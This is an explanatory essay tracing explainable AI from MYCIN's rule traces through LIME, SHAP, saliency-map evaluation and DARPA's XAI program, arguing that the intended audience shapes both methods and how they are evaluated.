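# How the Choice of Intended Audience Shaped Methods and Evaluation in Explainable AI

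## What it means to explain a model to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the outputs or behavior of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods range from printed lists of rules to scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers have aimed these methods at soldiers, doctors, loan applicants, regulators, programmers and scientists. The label became common after 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a program under that name. But the builders of medical expert systems had already faced the problem in the 1970s, and their systems are simple enough to show how an explanation that suits one reader can be nearly useless to another.

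An expert system gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders collected from specialists. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed during the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for infections such as meningitis. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The weight is how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions are certain. The program worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could establish the identity, then checked their conditions by applying further rules or asking the user.

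### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Every question came from a rule, so the program could display that rule on request. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, walk through a sample consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in a hospital. A user who types WHY sees Rule 037 in English. The program has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital, the organism probably (0.8) belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves one goal higher, to Rule 003, which uses the family to find the exact organism. Typing HOW moves down instead, to the basis for a finding. For the finding about oxygen, it shows Rule 027 and its two weights, 0.8 for this conclusion and 0.2 for a rival one. For the gram stain, the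 reply is that the user supplied it in answer to question 11.

During a consultation, MYCIN stored each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. The WHY command moved up this tree of goals, and HOW moved down it. MYCIN explained its reasoning by printing the relevant rules in English, using templates. The rules drew on a library of only 60 building blocks, each with a sentence pattern to fill in, so a new rule needed no new explanatory text.

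The first readers of these printouts were programmers. The project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces WHY to a debugging command, RULE, which Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in LISP code. At its weekly research meetings, the group realized that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a physician, so it built the translation mechanism. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. In 1973 Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, had argued that experts had to see the steps of a program's deduction so that they could correct them and improve the program directly. The Stanford group extended this argument from people who maintain a program to physicians who would only receive its advice, and by its own account it did so on intuition.

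The trace is close to ideal for a maintainer. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the trace gives the number of the rule responsible, the conditions that held and the weights that applied. The maintainer can then edit the rule and run the case again. The maintainer also already knows whether the rule makes medical sense, or can ask its author. A physician deciding whether to act on the advice has neither that knowledge nor access to the author.

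### What the rules left out

One MYCIN rule barred tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of that reason. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, gives this example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised at how little the explanations could help them.

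Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Support* is the causal reason behind a rule. For example, Rule 543 links steroid treatment to certain bacteria in meningitis because steroids weaken the immune response and let organisms that normally live in the body cause infection. *Strategy* is the plan that sets the order of questions. *Structure* is the classification of diseases and findings that a strategy relies on, such as the division between common and unusual causes. MYCIN followed a strategy of sorts, since whoever wrote Rule 543 had listed "meningitis" before "bacterial", so the program settled the general question first. But the program could not display that choice. MYCIN also tried competing rules in numerical order, which had no medical basis because the rules were numbered in the order people had typed them in.

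Teaching exposed these gaps, but it is harder to establish how much practicing physicians wanted medical justification instead of a rule trace. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians in and around Stanford, who rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. However, 85 of the respondents had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other physicians who received the questionnaire returned it. Teach and Shortliffe also did not ask whether a printed rule would count as an explanation.

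Better, though informal, evidence on that point came from MIT. In the spring of 1979, William Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis, and to voice their questions as they went. He did not formally analyze the transcripts, but he reports in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that some questions concerned method, such as how the program calculated a target figure. A description of the code could answer those. Other questions asked for reasons, which the program's explanation routines could not give. When one user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient faced surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

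### Two repairs: NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN for teaching, as NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, examine one rule connecting alcoholism to a kind of bacterial meningitis. A strategy of working from general to specific is implicit in the order of its first two conditions. A third condition, that only circumstantial evidence is available, reflects a principle for weighing evidence that is implicit in 40 pairs of rules. A fourth, that the patient is at least 17, only keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. NEOMYCIN separated this knowledge into a diagnostic strategy, a taxonomy of diseases, causal links, and everyday facts about the world.

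Hasling, Clancey and Rennels then wrote WHY and HOW commands for the new program, which they describe in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (1983). The program's strategy consisted of 30 tasks and 74 "metarules" (rules for choosing what to do next), none of which mentioned medicine. When a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in a hospital, the program displayed its current task, which was to round out the diagnosis with general questions about medical history. A student could use the same approach with another patient. The program could not yet justify its metarules, and Hasling and colleagues list this as future work. In one sentence about trials, they add that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy.

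Swartout focused on support, the reasons behind a program's steps. The older digitalis program, like MYCIN, produced explanations by translating its code, and the results could confuse a physician. Its explanation of a thyroid check included setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding the condition to an internal list. Several of these steps were bookkeeping. The medical reason for lowering the dose appeared nowhere, because a program can run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

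Swartout's system, XPLAIN, kept the reasons for a program's steps by using an automatic programmer to write the program. The automatic programmer started from an abstract goal, administering digitalis, and drew on two stores of knowledge. The first held causal facts, such as that both low potassium and digitalis make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The second held general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. Each time the automatic programmer broke a goal into smaller steps, it recorded the principle and facts it had used. A user who asked why the program needed a potassium level was therefore told how low potassium adds to the danger of digitalis and why the program would reduce the dose. If the user then asked about calcium, the system gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the similarity.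 Swartout credits the better explanations to this record more than to any improvement in generating English.

XPLAIN also took a lot of work to build, because the builders had to supply all this knowledge before the program existed. The version Swartout describes dealt with three conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis. He compares the old and new explanations side by side but does not report testing whether physicians made better use of the new ones.

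### From audience to question to measure

In each of the three systems, the audience's question determines what kind of explanation is needed, and the kind of explanation determines how to measure its success.

| Audience | Question | Explanation | Fitting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who maintains the rules | Which rule produced this result? | Trace of the rules used (MYCIN) | Speed and accuracy in finding a faulty rule |
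| Medical student | Why ask this now? | The plan behind the question (NEOMYCIN) | Skill in diagnosing new cases alone |
| Physician receiving advice | Is this sound for my patient? | The medical reason for the step (XPLAIN) | Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice |

The last column is an inference from the questions. Neither Hasling and colleagues nor Swartout took such measurements, and the Stanford group conceded in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a clinic. What people measure also depends on why they want explanations. The MYCIN history gives five reasons: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two are awkward because a persuasive explanation leads more physicians to follow the advice, and can do so even when the advice is bad. The goal in the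 third row of the table is *appropriate reliance*, meaning that the physician accepts the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Counting satisfied users cannot establish whether physicians do this.

It also helps to distinguish a method's *intended audience*, the people its builders say it is for, from its *actual users* and its *judge*, the reviewer, funder or court that decides whether it worked. MYCIN's intended audience was physicians, but they never used it routinely to treat patients. The obstacles were mostly practical. A physician would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a full consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The MYCIN group also doubted that physicians felt any need for help with antibiotics. From late 1978, MYCIN was used for demonstrations and student projects. The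 experts and engineers who built such systems found the explanations valuable for debugging, so the trace remained useful to the people Shortliffe had first written it for.

MYCIN was judged by a different group again, who rated its prescriptions rather than its explanations. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, had eight specialists compare the program's drug choices with those of nine human prescribers on ten meningitis cases. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65%, which a program with no explanations could also have earned. Funders judge research too, and the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute paid for the work on NEOMYCIN's explanations through their personnel and training programs. Because the intended audience was students and the sponsors' business was training, the record does not show how much the audience shaped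 the work and how much the funding did.

### Accuracy, understanding and tests with people

MYCIN's builders could print a rule because the program ran on rules. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that people can follow its decision rule directly, such as a short list of conditions or a small decision tree. Each MYCIN rule met that standard, even if the whole collection barely did. A large neural network has no such rules to print, so researchers produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an explanation of a model not designed to be understandable.

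The distinction matters for *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. The simplest explanations in Swartout's day were sentences that a programmer wrote in advance and attached to parts of the code. Swartout saw that these explanations became false if someone changed the code without updating them, which cannot happen when the explanation is translated from the code itself.

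An explanation can offer medical insight without being faithful to the program it explains. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection, for example that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs. A student learns more from that than from the bare rule. But MYCIN had never reasoned about the mouth or the lungs, so the restatement describes the disease and only loosely describes MYCIN. XPLAIN avoided this problem because its explanations used the same facts from which the automatic programmer had derived the code.

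A *mental model* is a person's idea of how a system behaves. It can be wrong even when every explanation is faithful. For example, a student who watches MYCIN consider bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis may conclude that good diagnosticians do the same, when the order came from how the rules were numbered. To find out what people have understood, researchers need a *user study*, an experiment or interview study with people who receive the explanations. Teach and Shortliffe's survey was not a user study, since its respondents rated statements about imaginary systems. A common user study is the *prediction test*, in which people predict the model's output from its explanation.

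User studies are slow and costly, and researchers often do without them. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 paper by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on real tasks. Physicians might diagnose actual patients with and without the explanations, while researchers compare the number of errors.
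- *Human-grounded* evaluation puts people, often without special training, on a simplified task. A prediction test with volunteers recruited online is an example.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute some property of the explanation or model that they take to indicate understandability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

Each level, from the first to the third, takes fewer resources than the one before and gives less direct evidence. A shallow tree is a sign of a good explanation only if someone has shown that the people in question understand shallow trees better, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the third level mainly for kinds of model that have already passed a test with people. The study that the MYCIN group said they would need would count as application-grounded, but they never ran it because it required a program in daily clinical use.

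### Who the audience is

"Physician" and "student" are rough labels, and two groups of researchers have tried to replace them with a system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role around a machine learning system. *Creators* build or own it. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs. *Executors* make decisions with its help, and *decision-subjects* are affected by those decisions. *Data-subjects* are the people whose personal data was used to train it. *Examiners* audit or investigate it.

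When someone applies for a loan, the clerk is the operator, the senior staff who set the lending policy are the executors, the applicant is the decision-subject, and past applicants are data-subjects. The system's creators want to improve it, executors want to decide well, and decision-subjects may want to challenge a decision or change it. These goals can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender worries that an applicant who knows too much will game the system. One person can also hold several roles. For example, a judge in a bail hearing both operates the system and makes the decision.

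Tomsett and colleagues report debating whether the patient in the medical case is an executor as well as the doctor. The doctor chooses a treatment with the system's help and answers for the choice, which makes the doctor an executor. But the patient may be one too, because the patient makes the final decision to accept or refuse the treatment.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they need. If a doctor and a patient are both executors, their role gives a designer very little guidance, because the two differ so much in medical knowledge that they probably need different explanations. "Creator" describes someone who understands machine learning and also wants to debug, but an auditor may want the same detailed view of individual cases without having the same training. People's needs also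 change as they get used to a system, even when their role stays the same. Suresh and colleagues object equally to schemes that rank people from novice to expert, since a single scale doesn't account for practical experience. NEOMYCIN had a crude scheme of this sort, in which users declared themselves either "domain" or "system" experts and the program adjusted some of its wording.

Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values). Each of these types can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider setting in which people encounter the system, which makes nine combinations. Needs have three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. An experienced nurse and a first-year medical student might both be operators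 of a diagnostic system. Under this scheme, the nurse has instrumental and personal knowledge of medicine, the student has some formal knowledge, and either may want to learn from the system or to check its advice.

The second scheme corrects the first by no longer inferring what someone wants to know from their job title. Suresh and colleagues tested it by classifying 58 papers on interpretability, which shows that it can describe existing work but not whether it helps designers produce better explanations. Roles are still useful because they record who has the power to decide and who bears the result. A loan applicant with a doctorate in machine learning may understand the lender's model as well as its creators do, but still depends on the lender's decision.

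## Feature attribution: promised to users, used by developers

The engineer who builds a lender's model and the applicant it evaluates can get very different use out of the same explanation. This is clear with *feature attribution*, which gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The features might be income and debt for a loan, and are usually pixels for a photograph. Researchers compute the scores by changing the input slightly or hiding parts of it and measuring how the output responds.

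### Three ways to score an input

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows, such as "dog". If that score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much the pixel mattered. A deep network is far more complicated, but very close to any one image it behaves almost like a weighted sum. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the weights of this local approximation, which are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes them all in a single pass. A color pixel has three derivatives, one per color channel, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. These values, drawn as an image, form a *saliency map*. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot, but larger changes can have quite different effects.

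LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides parts of the input instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it needs only the model's outputs. To explain how a classifier labeled a document, LIME takes these steps:

1. List the words in the document, each of which can be present or absent.
2. Make thousands of copies with random words deleted, and run the classifier on each copy.
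3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words to the classifier's outputs. The fitted weights are the explanation.

For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

where f is the original model and G is a set of simple models that could stand in for it. L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g on the altered copies, weighted by their closeness to x, which is πₓ. Ω is a penalty for complexity, and here it rules out any g that uses more than K words. LIME chooses the g with the smallest total. Because the copies are random, the scores carry some uncertainty of their own, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking.

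The third method borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. They call the result SHAP. Suppose a lender's model scores one applicant as follows:

| Known about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
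| Neither feature | 50 |
| Income only | 70 |
| Debt only | 40 |
| Income and debt | 55 |

When a feature is unknown, SHAP averages the model's output over the values the feature might take, so 50 is the average score across applicants. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over every set S of the other features

where F is the set of all features and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S. The factorials average this change over every order in which the features could become known. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

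- **Income** adds 20 points if it comes first (50 to 70) and 15 if it comes after debt (40 to 55). The average is +17.5.
- **Debt** takes away 10 points if it comes first (50 to 40) and 15 if it comes after income (70 to 55). The average is −12.5.

The two values sum to +5, the difference between the average score of 50 and this applicant's 55. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it along with two other conditions: a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation, since even twenty features have more than a million subsets. In practice, SHAP therefore relies on approximations, one of which is a version of LIME's regression with different weights.

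### What the loan scores are good for

Suppose the lender requires a score of 60 and so rejects this applicant. A developer can check the two values against what people know about lending. Income raised the score and debt lowered it, as they should. If debt had come out at +12.5, the developer would suspect a data error, such as a column with its sign reversed, and could correct the data and retrain the model. The developer can also compute the values for thousands of past applicants and look for a feature with an implausibly large effect, such as a customer number. If the values leave something unclear, the developer can run the model again.

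The applicant wants to know how to gain five points. The −12.5 doesn't show this, because it compares the applicant's debt with an unknown debt rather than with a smaller one the applicant could reach. Two models could give the same four scores in the table but differ on what happens if the applicant pays off $2,000. One might raise the score to 60 while the other leaves it at 55, and the applicant cannot run the lender's model to find out which it is. For this purpose, a statement of which change would reverse the decision is more useful than a statement of how much each feature contributed to it.

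### The users in the papers and the people in the tests

Simonyan and colleagues wrote for other computer vision researchers, who wanted to know what a network had learned about how each class looks, and they promised nothing to anyone else. They tested their saliency maps in a way that suited that audience, by using them to locate objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without the objects' locations.

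Ribeiro and colleagues made a much broader promise for LIME. They illustrated the method with a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor then decides whether to trust the model. They also ran more tests with people than was usual for a methods paper, but none involved a doctor or a patient.

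Some of the "users" were simulated. In one experiment, a program treated a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and rejected predictions that appeared to depend on them. The human participants were mostly crowd workers with no training in machine learning. They compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on its original test data but only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of websites, because it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same tests. In each condition, 100 workers saw explanations from both classifiers and picked the one they expected to do better in the real world. They usually picked the second, and did so more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method.

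Next, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. In the first round, ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Two more rounds, each with five new workers per classifier, produced 50 and then 250. Accuracy on the websites rose, and each chain of three workers needed only about 11 minutes in total.

The best-known test involved 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but some of it may have come from being asked twice, since no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Like the tests with crowd workers, this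 one was about finding a flaw in a model. Choosing between classifiers and repairing them are a developer's tasks, even when students or crowd workers perform them in an experiment.

SHAP was tested on tasks further from what it promised users. Lundberg and Lee say that their methods "help users interpret predictions", but they asked crowd workers to divide credit in two small puzzles. In one, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone but 2 with both. In the other, 52 people divided $5 among three men whose joint winnings were set by the highest score among them. The men had answered five, four and no questions correctly, and Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. The workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or a third method. This suggests that people find SHAP's division of credit natural when they already know the rule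 behind the total. But nobody had to use SHAP values to learn how an unfamiliar model worked, as a user would.

### Measures that need no audience

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) begin with the difficulty of explaining neural networks to end users, and then argue, with good reason, for keeping people out of the evaluation. Researchers had often judged a saliency map by whether it highlighted the object that a person would point to. But a network may recognize a cow by the grass around it. A faithful map would then highlight the grass, and a human judge would wrongly mark it down.

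RISE, their own method, covers an image with thousands of random masks and gives a high score to pixels that tend to be visible when the model is confident. To compare it with other methods, Petsiuk and colleagues defined two automatic measures:

- *Deletion* removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest-scored, and plots the model's probability for the class as they disappear. A good map makes the probability collapse quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
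- *Insertion* starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, so a large area is better.

Both are functionally grounded measures, which require only a model, an image and a map. The calculation is the same whether the intended audience is a radiologist or a programmer, so scores can improve for years without evidence that any audience understands the model better.

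Deletion and insertion have a technical weakness too, because photographs with missing pixels are unlike the model's training images. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch on a blank canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. The probability may therefore change because the image is unfamiliar, not because an important pixel is missing. One remedy is to remove the highest-scored pixels from the training images as well, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues credit the use of retraining to Sara Hooker and colleagues in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Retraining deals with the unfamiliar images, but it requires training new models, and the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

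The choice of measure can also determine which method scores best. Insertion favors maps that spread importance widely, while deletion favors sharply concentrated ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives this as the reason RISE excels at insertion and a newer method at deletion. Neither measure shows which kind of map is better for a reader.

### Maps that barely change when the model does

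A map that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should have looked very different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

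Simple gradient maps changed in both tests, as did the maps of Grad-CAM, a method that uses a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation did not pass. It computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps, and those of a hybrid with Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a model.

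Some other methods had mixed results, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. As layers were randomized, the outline of a bird remained visible in its maps, but the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative soon had no correlation with the original ranking. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed this change, which is a serious problem for an explanation meant mainly to be looked at.

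Good scores on deletion and insertion curves do not guarantee that a method will pass the sanity checks. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation fails these checks but performs well on other common measures. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the checks depend on the images used. It used pictures containing a digit and a shape, with one model trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and passed. In a picture with one main object, a map may look similar for every model because there is little else to highlight.

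This reply weakens the case for using the tests to rank methods, but it doesn't restore confidence in guided backpropagation for debugging. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues again found that its maps did not depend on the weights in a network's higher layers, and they cited a mathematical proof of similar behavior in related methods. Randomization has since become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to its own new method. The check can show that a map depends on the model, but it involves no people, so it cannot show that people will notice that dependence.

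### Tests with people looking for faults

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and examined what attributions revealed about each. They then recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and the attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average over noisy copies of the image) or integrated gradients.

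| Model | What the attributions revealed | Median rating (gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Comparison case | 4, 4, 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | Importance on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | Almost nothing, as maps looked the same with right and wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Top layer randomized | A change with some methods, none with guided backpropagation and its relatives | Testers rejected it |
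| Given unfamiliar kinds of image | Similar-looking maps, with different rankings of pixels | Testers did not recommend it |

The attributions were most useful for the misleading backgrounds. In the technical test, every bird had appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo, and the maps highlighted the scenery. Testers often reported that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, and their ratings fell with two of the three methods, but some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may depend more on attributions in a subject they know less about than dogs. But those people would also find it harder to tell whether the model was relying on the right features.

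Data scientists should be a better audience, since they know what a model is and are used to charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about everyday problems with data. They then planted six such problems in a set of US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as careless handling of missing values might do, and the model's predictions then jumped at 38. Eleven data scientists at the company explored the model, five with SHAP and six with a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

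On average, the eleven participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed the odd ages, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." That person was using the interpretable model, so the difficulty was not limited to post-hoc explanation. Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values but trusted them because the tool was popular.

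Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and few in either group voiced suspicions. On average, participants considered the model ready for deployment. Those with the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP. Every group used a tool, so the study can't establish whether the tools helped or hurt compared with ordinary data analysis. It does show that members of a technical audience can still misread attributions.

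### Who received the explanations at work

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) report interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organizations. Roughly 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and many of them hoped these tools would help with debugging. The other 30 or so discussed how their organizations used explanations, if at all. Feature attribution was the most common technique, most often in the form of Shapley values, and machine learning engineers and researchers were the most common readers.

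Bhatt and colleagues describe eight deployments in detail. In five, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three, they went to end users who rely on a model's output to do their jobs: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Bhatt and colleagues do not list the people affected by the decisions as the audience for any of the eight. For all three groups of end users, the organizations judged explanations by "completeness", the property that the scores add up to the model's output. The loan scores of +17.5 and −12.5 meet this criterion, and would do so even if every loan officer misread them.

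One company in the study supplied lenders with Shapley values much like these. Risk analysts reviewed them before a model went into use, to check that it relied on the same features as a person would. The company hoped that customer support staff could eventually tell applicants what share of a decision each feature accounted for, but applicants did not yet see the explanations. The interviews suggest several reasons for this caution. Attributions can expose correlations that make no causal sense, which engineers can investigate but customers would only find confusing. Some kinds of explanation take too long to compute on demand, and some could leak private data. The sample was not random, since most of the organizations with deployments belonged to one industry and nonprofit partnership, and the findings date from 2019. They still agree with the loan example, in that the explanations went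 to people who could change the model.

### The case for attribution as a developer's tool

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that debugging is a worthwhile use in itself. At another company in the interviews, which built systems to read drivers' facial expressions, heatmaps helped engineers work out why the software detected smiles that weren't there. The company also found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. LIME's crowd workers removed misleading words, and the maps in the 2020 bug study did highlight the planted backgrounds. In each case, the model's fault was relying on something visible in the input that a person could recognize as irrelevant.

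Attribution is weaker outside that situation. It gave little sign of the wrong labels, and the driver-monitoring company could not combine its heatmaps across 100 million video frames, so engineers had to check one clip at a time. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from existing debugging tests may not carry over to real projects. More recent evidence of usefulness comes mainly from users' own accounts. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution, about half had wanted to debug a model, and 44.1% said that explanation methods had helped significantly. Such self-reports are weak evidence, because Kaur's data scientists also felt that they understood their tools.

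A theoretical argument helps explain why developers gain more than other audiences. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman observes that an attribution is computed from the input and the model's prediction, so a perfectly rational person who already had both would learn nothing new about the case from it. Real people can still benefit, because an attribution lets them compare how the model uses the features with how they think it should. An engineer who knows that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf can notice the model relying on it and fix the training data. A loan applicant may recognize an irrelevant feature just as well but cannot retrain the model.

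## How DARPA built a program around the military end user

An intelligence analyst who receives an alert from an image classifier has to act on it but cannot retrain the model, much like the loan officers in Bhatt's interviews. DARPA chose this kind of end user as the audience for its XAI program. The agency formulated the program in 2015, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016, and research began in May 2017.

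DARPA blamed the problem partly on AI's success. Expert systems such as MYCIN could print a trace of their reasoning, but they were expensive to build and broke down too easily in the real world. Machine learning models worked much better, but people could not understand them. DARPA wanted new models that end users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Appropriate trust is the same goal as appropriate reliance. An analyst can waste time on false alarms by believing every alert, or miss real events by believing none.

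### The analyst and the operator

DARPA described two users, an analyst and an operator. The analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of data, and must decide which items to pursue and which to report as evidence. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software can get worse as the data changes. The operator tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how and when to use it on future missions, often in conditions its designers did not plan for. David Gunning, the program's manager, said in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that after a mission an operator would want a debriefing on why the vehicle succeeded, failed or turned around.

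In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user would ask an AI system. The table adds an example of each question for the two users.

| Question | Analyst | Drone operator |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | What in this video triggered the alert? | Why did the drone turn back? |
| Why not something else? | Why this truck and not the one beside it? | Why not take the shorter route? |
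| When do you succeed? | On what footage are alerts reliable? | Which missions suit it? |
| When do you fail? | What sets off false alarms? | What conditions confuse it? |
| When can I trust you? | Should I report this item? | Should I send it out tomorrow? |
| How do I correct an error? | How do I stop a repeated false alarm? | How do I change what it does next time? |

A score for each pixel answers at most the first question. The middle questions concern how the system behaves across many cases, including ones the user has not seen yet. DARPA thought that most machine learning techniques of the time could not correct errors, and its evaluation plan listed error correction as "extra credit".

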